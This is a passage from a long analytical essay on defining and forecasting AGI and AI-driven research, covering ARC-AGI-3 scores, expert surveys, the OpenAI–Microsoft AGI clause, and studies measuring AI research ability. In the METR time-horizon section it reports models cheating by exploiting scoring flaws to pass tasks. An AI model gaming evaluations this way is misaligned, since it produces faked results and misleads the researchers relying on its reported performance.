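The sum can also hide a serious weakness. A system with full marks on everything except storing memories would score 90, which sounds close to a well-educated adult, but an employee who forgot each day's work overnight would not seem 90% as good as a normal one. In people, the abilities on the list tend to go together, so an average is a decent summary. An AI system can be excellent at one ability and very poor at another, and the average then hides what an employer would most want to know.

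Todd, writing in early 2026, doubts that even a score of 100 would be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to test. If he is right, AI could meet the definition given by Hendrycks and colleagues before it reaches AGI.

### Passing the test

Researchers disagree about whether doing well on ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks that Chollet began in 2019, shows progress towards AGI. In the first version, a system had to work out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and use it to complete a new one. When OpenAI's o3 model did well on it, some researchers called this a breakthrough towards AGI. Others said in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* that the test had never measured such progress. "There's nothing about ARC that's general", said Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley. José Hernández-Orallo, another computer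 scientist, thought it might only measure how well a model recognises images. A model with enough computing power could also generate a huge number of possible grids and pick the best, which isn't what people mean by reasoning.

ARC-AGI-3 made that harder by replacing the grids with unfamiliar games, all of which people can solve. When it came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30%. On 3 September, ARC Prize published two results for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

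This is a far better subject for forecasts than "AGI". Someone who predicted in March that no model would pass 50% that year would have known by September that the forecast was wrong, and no argument over definitions could have changed that.

It still isn't obvious which of the two results measures Astra. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the fair comparison because it comes from a harness that works the same way for every company's models, whereas the adapter behind the 99.9% result uses features that OpenAI designed. That makes 62.7% the right figure for comparing Astra with a rival. But there is a good reason to use 99.9% when asking whether AI can now play these games, since we consider an accountant able to add even if she uses a spreadsheet. A definition of AGI based on the benchmark would have to specify whether "the AI" means the model alone or the model with tools such as the adapter.

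OpenAI said that Astra, which scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, "saturates" the test. ARC Prize, which wrote the test, said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. If ARC Prize doesn't accept that score as proof of AGI, the test doesn't define AGI. Under a definition, every system that passes would be AGI and every system that fails would not. At most, ARC-AGI-3 can show that a system is not AGI.

Chollet has offered something closer to a definition. When o3 did well on the first version of ARC-AGI, he wrote that we will know AGI has arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. On that account, each ARC-AGI benchmark is an attempt to show that AGI hasn't arrived, and a system that beats one removes only one piece of evidence against its arrival. The view is sensible, but it gives forecasters no single result to wait for. They could instead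 forecast whether ARC Prize will go two years without finding a new test that people pass and the best AI fails. That question could be scored, but the answer might be yes only because ARC Prize ran short of good ideas.

Metaculus's checklists don't have this problem, because the question resolves when a system passes, whether or not anybody thinks that system is AGI. But this makes "AGI" in the question's title little more than a label for the checklist.

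### Disagreements that a definition won't settle

The AI Impacts data show that forecasters would still disagree widely if they all agreed on the wording. Adamczewski reports that when the 2023 respondents were asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the median answer was 30%, but the 15th percentile was 4% and the 85th was 75%. They had all read the same definition in the same format. Some may have interpreted "every task" differently, but it's hard to believe that this explains most of the range. They seem to expect different things from AI. Many don't realise how much they disagree, as 44% told Grace and colleagues that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist.

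Different groups also give different dates for almost the same event. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group who were given nearly the same wording as AI Impacts uses. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, twelve years before the researchers' date of 2042. Epoch AI suggests thinking of them as junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community, so the people who chose to take part probably explain much of the difference. (Definitions slip even here. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives the same median for what seems to be the same survey, but describes HLMI as beating humans at every *cognitive* task, whereas Epoch AI thought the wording included robotics.)

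Forecasters can still disagree about a narrower event. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, as measured by METR. Although that definition leaves little room for interpretation, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. But all three groups could later find out who was right, which is the main benefit of a good definition.

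When one person gives different dates for two questions, the difference can only come from the questions, not from disagreement between experts. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and puts a 50% chance on it by 2034. It separately gives a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after that. These forecasts put the relevant period in the 2030s for readers interested in what AI can do and in the 2040s for those interested in employment.

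The same check helps with forecasts of RSI. Todd gives about a 25% chance that AI able to automate AI research will exist before 2029, while Clark gives at least 60% for the same deadline. Clark also explains his forecast by what AI will be able to do, so most of the gap probably comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

Researchers also disagree about whether AGI already exists. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Of the researchers, 22.3% said it already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 3.9% thought it impossible. They could all try the same public models, so those who said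 AGI existed and those who said it didn't probably disagree more about how wide "a wide range" has to be than about what the models can do.

The 103 researchers polled also answered a question about RSI, defined as a system helping to create a better version of itself that can continue the process with little human involvement. Of them, 26.2% said it already existed, 21.4% expected it within two years, 35% expected it to take between three and 25 years, and 2.9% said it would never happen. The 26.2% is four people more than the 22.3% who said AGI already existed, so the researchers were about as divided over whether RSI had already happened as they were over AGI. That is partly because a system that "helps" could be anything from a coding assistant to a machine that runs the laboratory, and partly because the best evidence is inside companies that most of the researchers don't work for.

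## When vagueness is an evasion

Most people who leave "AGI" undefined are just using the word as everyone around them does. But an undefined term can also let speakers avoid ever admitting a mistake, whether they expect AGI soon, doubt it will come, or fear it.

### Three ways to avoid being wrong

One way is to decide what counts as success after the event. Suppose that Ana predicts AGI by 2030, Ben predicts that it won't arrive by then, and neither defines it. Suppose also that there are four common definitions, and that AI has a 30% chance of meeting each by 2030, independently of the others. If Ana had committed to one definition, she would have had a 30% chance of being right. If she chooses afterwards, she only needs AI to meet at least one of the four, and the chance of that is

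1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76

Ben only needs AI to miss at least one:

1 − 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.99

About 75% of the time, AI meets some definitions and misses others, and both forecasters can claim they were right. Real definitions overlap, so the true figures would be less extreme, but a forecaster who can pick a definition afterwards always has at least as good a chance of claiming success as one who picks it beforehand.

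Sam Altman did something like this on a podcast. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* quotes him proposing that everyone agree AGI "kinda went whooshing by", and conceding, "okay, fine, we built AGIs". His reason was that "we never defined that". This is odd coming from the head of OpenAI, whose Charter has defined AGI since 2018, though he may have meant the whole field. He did better with superintelligence, suggesting in advance that it means a system that would do a better job than any person, even one helped by AI, as US president or as head of a major company or very large laboratory.

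Another way to evade is to make a strong claim and retreat to a weaker one when challenged. Greg Brockman ended the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era", which Axios quoted in its headline, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler. He had replaced a claim that would be momentous if true with one that nobody could disprove. Brockman did tell the reporters he was giving a personal view, and Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim.

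Sceptics can retreat in the same way, from "AI can't reason" to "AI doesn't reason as people do", which could be true even if AI did every job. Someone who warns that AGI will kill us all within five years can fall back on the claim that powerful technology carries risks.

The last way is to keep objecting that the term is undefined after someone has asked a precise question. If someone asks only when AGI will arrive, "What do you mean by AGI?" is a good reply. But if they then ask whether AI will outperform people at most paid remote work by 2030, it is an evasion to keep complaining about the word "AGI". "I don't know" and "5%" would both be honest answers.

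OpenAI could have asked a fairly precise question about Astra, because its Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work and its GDPval benchmark tests realistic work tasks. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out that neither the launch announcement nor the system card included a GDPval score. It also concedes that the omission doesn't disprove AGI, and that even a high score wouldn't have proved it because GDPval covers one-off tasks, not jobs that last for months. OpenAI did publish some unflattering results. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow.

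### The agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft

From 2019 to 2026, the arrival of AGI would have had legal consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the companies' statements changed. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. Under the clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's Charter publicly defined AGI, but as Willison says, a contract that depends on AGI needs a more concrete definition.

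The clause gave the two companies opposite interests. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI's nonprofit board could trigger it by declaring AGI, so Microsoft had to worry that the board would do so too early. Goldman says Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, was reportedly pushing to remove the clause and had considered walking away from the deal.

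In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial test for AGI the year before. According to a summary of the report that Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The companies had not disclosed the agreement, and the figure comes from documents OpenAI had given to investors.

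Profit is far easier to measure than generality, but it depends on much besides the AI. If three companies had equally capable systems, competition might push prices so low that none of them earned $100 billion. A company with no competitors might earn that much from a chatbot that showed advertisements. The reported test was also based on what the systems *could* earn, so the parties to the deal might still have argued over sales forecasts. The threshold is strange as a definition of intelligence but makes sense as an investment term, because it lets OpenAI cut off its investors' access only when its technology can pay them in full.

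The next version, which OpenAI (2025) announced in October, required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft would continue until the panel did so, so OpenAI could not end them just by declaring AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products no longer depended on AGI and would run through 2032. But the announcement didn't name the panel's members or give the definition they would apply.

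A panel like this would have been under a lot of pressure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI earned $50 billion a year and paid Microsoft a fifth of it. Verifying AGI one year earlier would have saved OpenAI $10 billion. The experts would also have had to rule on a term whose meaning their field has never agreed on.

They never had to. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged, but two months later they rewrote the deal. Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April that OpenAI's payments will run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison concluded that the clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same.

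| Date | Test for AGI | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | No public test beyond the Charter's definition | Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology |
| 2023, as reported | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profit | The same |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an expert panel verifies it | Payments to Microsoft, exclusivity, rights to research methods |
| April 2026 | None | Nothing |

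The two companies had good lawyers and strong reasons to want a workable test, yet they tried a sum of money, then a panel, and finally settled on calendar dates. This is good evidence that "AGI" can't work as a contract term when the parties' interests conflict. It is weaker evidence about forecasts, because a forecaster and her readers usually want the same thing from a definition, and she isn't paid to have the event declared early.

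A company can also have a financial reason to keep a term vague. Goldman mentions a Wired report that people at OpenAI debated whether publishing a paper on measuring AI progress could make it harder for the company to declare AGI. If OpenAI had published a scale, Microsoft could have cited it to dispute such a declaration.

Brockman welcomed the AGI era 129 days after the clause ended, and Tech Trenches puts the two events side by side. The timing doesn't show much about whether the companies changed the deal so that OpenAI could claim AGI, because OpenAI's financial incentive had been to make that claim while the clause was still in force, when verification would have ended its payments. By the time Brockman made his claim, though, OpenAI no longer had to convince a panel, or a partner who stood to lose money if the claim was true.

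### Executives who set the term aside

In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. In an interview published the same month, he said AGI had "become a very sloppy term", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. When CNBC asked him that August whether OpenAI's new model, GPT-5, brought AGI any closer, he replied that AGI was "not a super useful term" (Newsio, 2025). A year later, according to Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026), he told TIME that OpenAI would have a system he would consider AGI before the end of 2026, and Mark Chen, the company's head of research, estimated that it was about 80% of the way there. Infobae points out that no scale exists for measuring that 80%.

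Jensen Huang changed his position faster. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Earnings* reports that on Nvidia's earnings call of 26 August 2026 he said AI had already achieved AGI "for many tasks" and called such milestones "kind of senseless at this point". Eleven days later he posted, "AGI has arrived." His first statement hardly needed the term "AGI", since computers have matched people at many tasks for years and "general" was supposed to mean more than that.

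Executives at AI companies may have an innocent reason for dropping the term. Helen Toner argued that it stops being useful as AI gets close to it, and they might well notice that early. Altman gave similar reasons. AI Magazine (2025) reports him saying that people define AGI differently, and that even the same person often uses different definitions. He offered OpenAI's five-level scale as a more specific way to describe progress, and thought the year in which anyone declares AGI mattered far less than whether AI keeps improving at the same rate. Huang also proposed a replacement. According to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn't really matter*, he would ask whether AI does useful work and generates "profitable tokens". TechRadar objects that profit is a poor measure because scams are profitable too.

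Others suspect self-interest. Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI's dangers, told Goldman that Altman was trying to avoid regulation. He compared Altman to a cocaine salesman who says it's unclear whether cocaine is really a drug. Goldman also connects the wider retreat with the disappointing launch of GPT-5, since a company that has missed a target might welcome the claim that the target never made sense. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* suggests a simpler motive for Huang.

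Altman called the term AGI sloppy seven months before GPT-5 launched, so GPT-5 can't explain his first doubts about it. The innocent explanation fits his and Huang's reasons for dropping the term quite well, but it doesn't explain why they started using it again. If AGI is a senseless milestone, a customer's claim to have reached it doesn't make it meaningful.

Even if Tegmark is right about Altman's motives, Altman may be right about the term. Having an interest in a claim is a reason for others to check it, but it doesn't make the claim less likely to be true. Toner and several of the academic critics, who had no agreement with Microsoft, also say that people use "AGI" in incompatible ways. We should therefore judge the argument from missing definitions on its merits, whoever finds it convenient. We should judge the arguments of AI's critics the same way, even though some of them have books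 to sell.

### Does the vagueness protect companies?

Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, think the vagueness of "AGI" serves a purpose. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they call the term "a means to avoid accountability" for technology executives who collect billions in private investment and public money. They say its definitions mostly suit the financial interests of the people trying to build it, or the beliefs of fringe ideologies. They add that promises of AGI have helped motivate limits on regulation, including a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed.

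In one of their examples of how this could work, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said people shouldn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI will solve climate change. The emissions are happening now and anyone can measure them, but the promised benefit has no date and depends on a machine that nobody has described. Nobody will ever be able to say that Schmidt's promise has failed. If a power company promised to halve its emissions by 2035, regulators could check that year whether it had.

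They also cite Demis Hassabis's suggestion that autonomous AI scientists will help to eliminate all diseases within five to ten years. This forecast may be wildly optimistic, but it isn't especially vague, because if people still get ill in 2035, we will know he was wrong.

Hanna and Bender agree with Tegmark that companies want to escape regulation, but they think companies do it by talking about AGI, while he thinks Altman does it by refusing to. Both could be right, since Tegmark also says companies find it smarter to discuss AGI privately with investors. But if using the term and avoiding it both count as evidence of evasion, the charge is as hard to refute as a forecast that leaves AGI undefined. It would be more informative to see whether a company accepts duties written without the term, such as publishing its results on a named list of tests.

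### Moving the goalposts

Defenders of AI's progress make the opposite charge, that sceptics raise the standard whenever a system meets it. Musser describes how the field redrew the boundary to keep machines and people apart after programs won at chess and Go and after chatbots appeared. According to AI Magazine, Altman told a 2025 conference that most people would have said the current ChatGPT was AGI "for sure" if they had been shown it a few years earlier.

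The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that Huang's announcement came with no evidence and no definitions. The research firm Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agrees about Huang but criticizes Marcus in particular. It complains that he helped develop one definition of AGI, the ten-ability score that Hendrycks and colleagues published, and then shifted the debate to a harder list of ten tasks from a bet.

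Sceptics reply that the old tests were poor measures of intelligence. Grandmaster chess seemed to require general intelligence until a program won by searching through enormous numbers of positions, and that program couldn't do anything else. Sceptics who stopped counting chess had learned that it was bad evidence of intelligence, and they could have learned this without changing what they meant by the word.

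That reply is sound, but a sceptic can call any test a poor proxy once a system has passed it. The reply is more convincing if the sceptic can point to something the system still can't do, and much more so if they set the standard beforehand. Chollet set his standard (no more tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI) well before Astra's release, so ARC Prize wasn't changing the standard when it declined to treat Astra's 99.9% as proof of AGI.

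Marcus also deserves less criticism than Forrester suggests. He published the ten tasks in December 2024, before the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues and about 20 months before Astra, so he was returning to an old standard. Forrester still has a point, because someone who endorses two standards can cite whichever one the latest system fails. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports Marcus's view that Astra falls short of the conventional definitions of AGI. That view would be easier to check if he scored Astra on both of the standards he has endorsed.

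People can also change the definition of AGI to make it easier to meet. Musser writes that the leading AI companies are now trying to collapse the boundary that the field used to defend. Altman's suggestion that we had already passed AGI is an example.

### A test of good faith

It's hard to find out why someone prefers a vague term, but you can ask whether they will accept a more precise version of the question and name evidence that would change their mind. When the results come in, you can see whether they still accept that question and that evidence.

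Someone can accept a sharpened question without betting on it. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk after he made a prediction about AGI on Twitter. Musk later guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus disputed that too in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, and the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the stakes to $10 million. Someone might decline such a bet because he dislikes gambling or thinks the odds are poor, but he could still state his probability on the same terms without risking any money.

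Marcus did find an opponent in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on ten tasks:

- follow a new film, know when to laugh, and answer questions about its plot and characters
- do much the same for a new novel
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
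- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
- translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

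The books, screenplays and discoveries must involve little or no human help. If AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus donates $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage donates $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. On those stakes, Brundage should expect to come out ahead only if his chance of winning is above

20,000 / (20,000 + 2,000) ≈ 0.91

On Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave him 17%. If they were right, his expected loss was 0.83 × $20,000 − 0.17 × $2,000, or about $16,300. (The 91% is only a rough guide to his confidence, because both men promised to donate their own stakes whoever wins, which leaves only the choice of charity at risk.)

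The terms avoid some of the problems with other forecasting questions. A task counts if AI could do it with roughly $1 million of computing power and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has tried, so the result doesn't depend on whether a company chooses to have its AI play *Montezuma's Revenge*. The men also changed the terms in good faith, openly and together, before the deadline. After a mathematician, Daniel Litt, raised concerns about the proof task, they limited it to proofs that build on mathematics already in computer-checkable libraries, and suggested that success would mean translating 20 out of 20.

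But judges chosen by mutual agreement will have to decide what counts as "Pulitzer-caliber" and how general the systems have to be, so the bet would fail the clairvoyant test. The bet also sets a demanding standard for AGI. Even if AI managed all seven of the other tasks, Brundage would still need it to produce a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery, which hardly any humans can do. Marcus and Brundage agreed that completing eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality, but not that completing only seven would be evidence against it, so a win for Marcus wouldn't show that AGI had failed to arrive.

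The bet has about 15 months left. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results are probably most relevant to the video-game task, because Business Standard reports that Astra, with the adapter, used fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of the levels. But those games are small, closed puzzles, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports ARC Prize's warning that they don't capture the open-ended complexity of the real world. The judges may well want to see Astra's successors learn a commercial game.

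Brundage and Marcus have both accepted a more precise question, and Marcus has named evidence that should shift his view. Nobody can know whether they will keep to these terms until the judges rule. If AI does eight of the tasks, Marcus will have to treat that as strong evidence of generality, even if he has since found something else it does badly. Brundage will have to admit that he was overconfident if it does six, however impressive those six are.

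## Measuring whether AI can do AI research

Marcus and Brundage had to agree on ten tasks before they could bet on general intelligence. Someone who wants to test for partial RSI can start with a chain of three claims instead:

1. AI completes research tasks.
2. So AI researchers produce more.
3. So AI capabilities improve faster.

If the better AI can then complete more research tasks, the chain starts again.

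Either "so" can fail. AI might complete tasks that nobody needed, or researchers might produce more ideas than they have the computing power to test. There is also a limit to what anyone gains by speeding up only part of a job. Suppose that a researcher spends 40% of her week writing code, and AI makes her ten times as fast at it. The same work then takes

0.6 + 0.4/10 = 0.64

of a week, so she gets about 1.6 times as much done. Even if the coding took no time at all, she would manage only 1.7 times as much. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic reports that it has already run into it. As AI writes more of the company's code, people's capacity to review that code has become a new bottleneck.

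Full recursive self-improvement would involve no human researchers, so AI would have no human output to raise. AI would have to complete every research task itself, including deciding what to work on.

### Tasks with a score

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, its staff give it the same task, which is to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

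Because the task stays the same, the results show clearly that the newer model is much better at this kind of work, but they don't show that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast. The company warns that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. If well-tuned code takes 100 minutes to run and the best possible version would take 80, no AI could make it more than 1.25 times as fast.

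In another study, Anthropic gave its agents more freedom, and they designed every experiment themselves. They studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week, while the agents reached 97%.

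The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, and used about $18,000 of computing power. Humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells, so some of what raised the score was specific to the experiment.

### Time horizons

METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains the method. METR hires programmers to do tasks that take from a few seconds to about 30 hours, and records how long they need. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and estimates the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

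A time horizon of 12 hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a programmer 12 hours. It doesn't mean that the model works for 12 hours, or that it can replace a programmer for a day and a half. The same scale can be used to compare very different models: GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds, and GPT-5 had one of about three hours, which is about 5,400 times as long.

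The method works badly once a model can do most of the longest tasks. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to about 8 or 20 hours. Longer tasks would help, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many programmers would also have to quit their jobs to take part.

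Better tasks alone would not have settled the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In June 2026 METR estimated it at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated. A model cheats if it passes without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Counting those runs as failures rather than successes lowers the estimate.

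Whether to count cheating as failure depends on what is being measured. A faked result is no use to a researcher who asked for a faster program, so a measure of how much AI helps researchers should count it as a failure. But a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the cheat as a failure could understate its abilities. METR's highest figure is at least 24 times its lowest. Anthropic says that time horizons have been doubling roughly every four months, and at that rate the gap equals about 18 months of progress. A prediction that GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon would exceed 24 hours would be right by two of METR's figures and wrong by the third.

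Even when AI passes a test without cheating, its work may not be useful. METR's *Notes*, a page of its less polished research, describes a study of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI fixes bugs in real software. The people who maintain that software would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests. So a claim that AI completes research tasks needs to define "completes", and a passing score is only one possible definition.

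### Research without a score

In all of these tests, someone had decided beforehand what counts as success. Researchers often have to decide that themselves, which includes choosing what evidence would answer the question and noticing when an approach has failed.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with a "shadow evaluation". They asked an AI agent to answer the central question of a good research paper that wasn't public yet, so the agent couldn't look up the answer. The paper's authors, who had already spent months on the question, then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

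They did this for two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in the data given to a certain kind of AI model. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model, additional computing power for experiments, and full access to the web.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, debugged the machines they had rented, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. The team stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, to extend the deadline by a day and to ask for clearer writing. This surprised the collaborators who had made predictions beforehand. Of the 11 who had predicted whether the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors, nine thought they would.

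The original authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, close to the authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent had set aside 42 hours to explore different approaches but settled on one after five hours. Both agents spent less than half of their budgets for running the model. AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, often for the same reasons the human experts later gave, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research.

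Two papers is a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Some of them also co-wrote the study, as did Narayanan and Kapoor, who already expected AI research to have other bottlenecks. But both agents broke the conference's page limit, which a non-expert can verify, and the team published the reviews so that others could judge them. Kirgis and colleagues got a similar result when they repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and they plan to try newer models.

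The obvious alternative is to send AI-written papers to conferences without telling the reviewers who wrote them. One system got a paper past the reviewers of a workshop in this way, out of three that its developers submitted. But conference reviews are unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have failed on a second try. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, ten of them have a

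1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

chance of producing at least one success.

Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement one decision at a time. It found 129 moments in its researchers' sessions with Claude when the researcher went down a wrong path. It showed various models the session up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

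It would be a mistake to conclude that the model has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the test used only moments when the human's choice could have been better. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the human's choice was already strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If one decision in ten were a wrong turn, a model with those rates would beat the human

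0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.20 ≈ 0.24

or 24% of the time. That is still useful if the researcher can tell which suggestions are good.

How much the two rejections matter depends on how AI progress happens. Clark thinks it comes mostly from making systems bigger and fixing what breaks, which is work that can be scored. If so, the agents' success on Anthropic's scored tasks is a better guide to future progress than their failure at NeurIPS papers. Kirgis and colleagues admit they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies depends on open-ended research.

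### Do people get more done?

An experiment is the best way to find out whether AI makes people more productive. METR ran one from February to June 2025 with experienced open-source software developers. The developers listed the tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI.

That result is now history, because it comes from the AI tools of early 2025. METR (2026) reported a follow-up in February with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones:

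| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

If tasks take 18% less time, a developer can do about 1.22 times as many in the same period. But both newer intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

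METR thinks the true effect was probably larger, because the study was missing the people and tasks that AI helps most. More developers than before refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

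Suppose a developer has that task and another that takes ten hours by hand and nine with AI. AI cuts the total from 30 hours to 11, a saving of 63%. If the developer submits only the second task, METR measures a saving of 10%.

Time per task has also become harder to define. Developers now start an AI agent on one task and work on something else while it runs, so the hours they spend on a task may differ from the hours it takes to finish. METR believes AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data only very weak evidence of how much more.

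METR is considering two other designs that would stop participants from holding back the tasks that AI does best. It could assign the tasks itself, but they would be less like people's real work. It could also have some people use AI for everything and others not use it at all, but then even more of the keenest AI users would probably refuse to join. Both designs would still study open-source developers, and the chain needs evidence about researchers at AI companies.

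### Asking the staff and counting the code

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assesses a risk report from Anthropic, also warns that getting well-calibrated answers from surveys like this is difficult.

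Counting code avoids people's impressions, but someone still has to convert code into research. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that if Anthropic's staff merge eight times as much code, standard economic assumptions imply that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. The conversion depends on how much code matters. As an illustration, suppose that eight times as much code multiplies research output by

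8^α

where α is between 0 and 1 and is larger the more research depends on code. If α is 1/2, output rises 2.8 times. If α is 1/5, it rises only 1.5 times. Output doubles when α is 1/3. Two people could accept the same count of code and disagree about whether researchers had doubled their output.

The count has since become hard to believe as a measure of useful work. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai) reports that the company's filing for its stock-market listing puts the daily volume of code per engineer in July to September 2026 at more than 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic had reported eight times the 2024 level for the quarter before, and had said that figure almost certainly overstated the real gain. The two figures may not count quite the same thing, but it is hard to imagine that engineers became more than five times as productive in three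 months by any definition.

### How companies grade their own research

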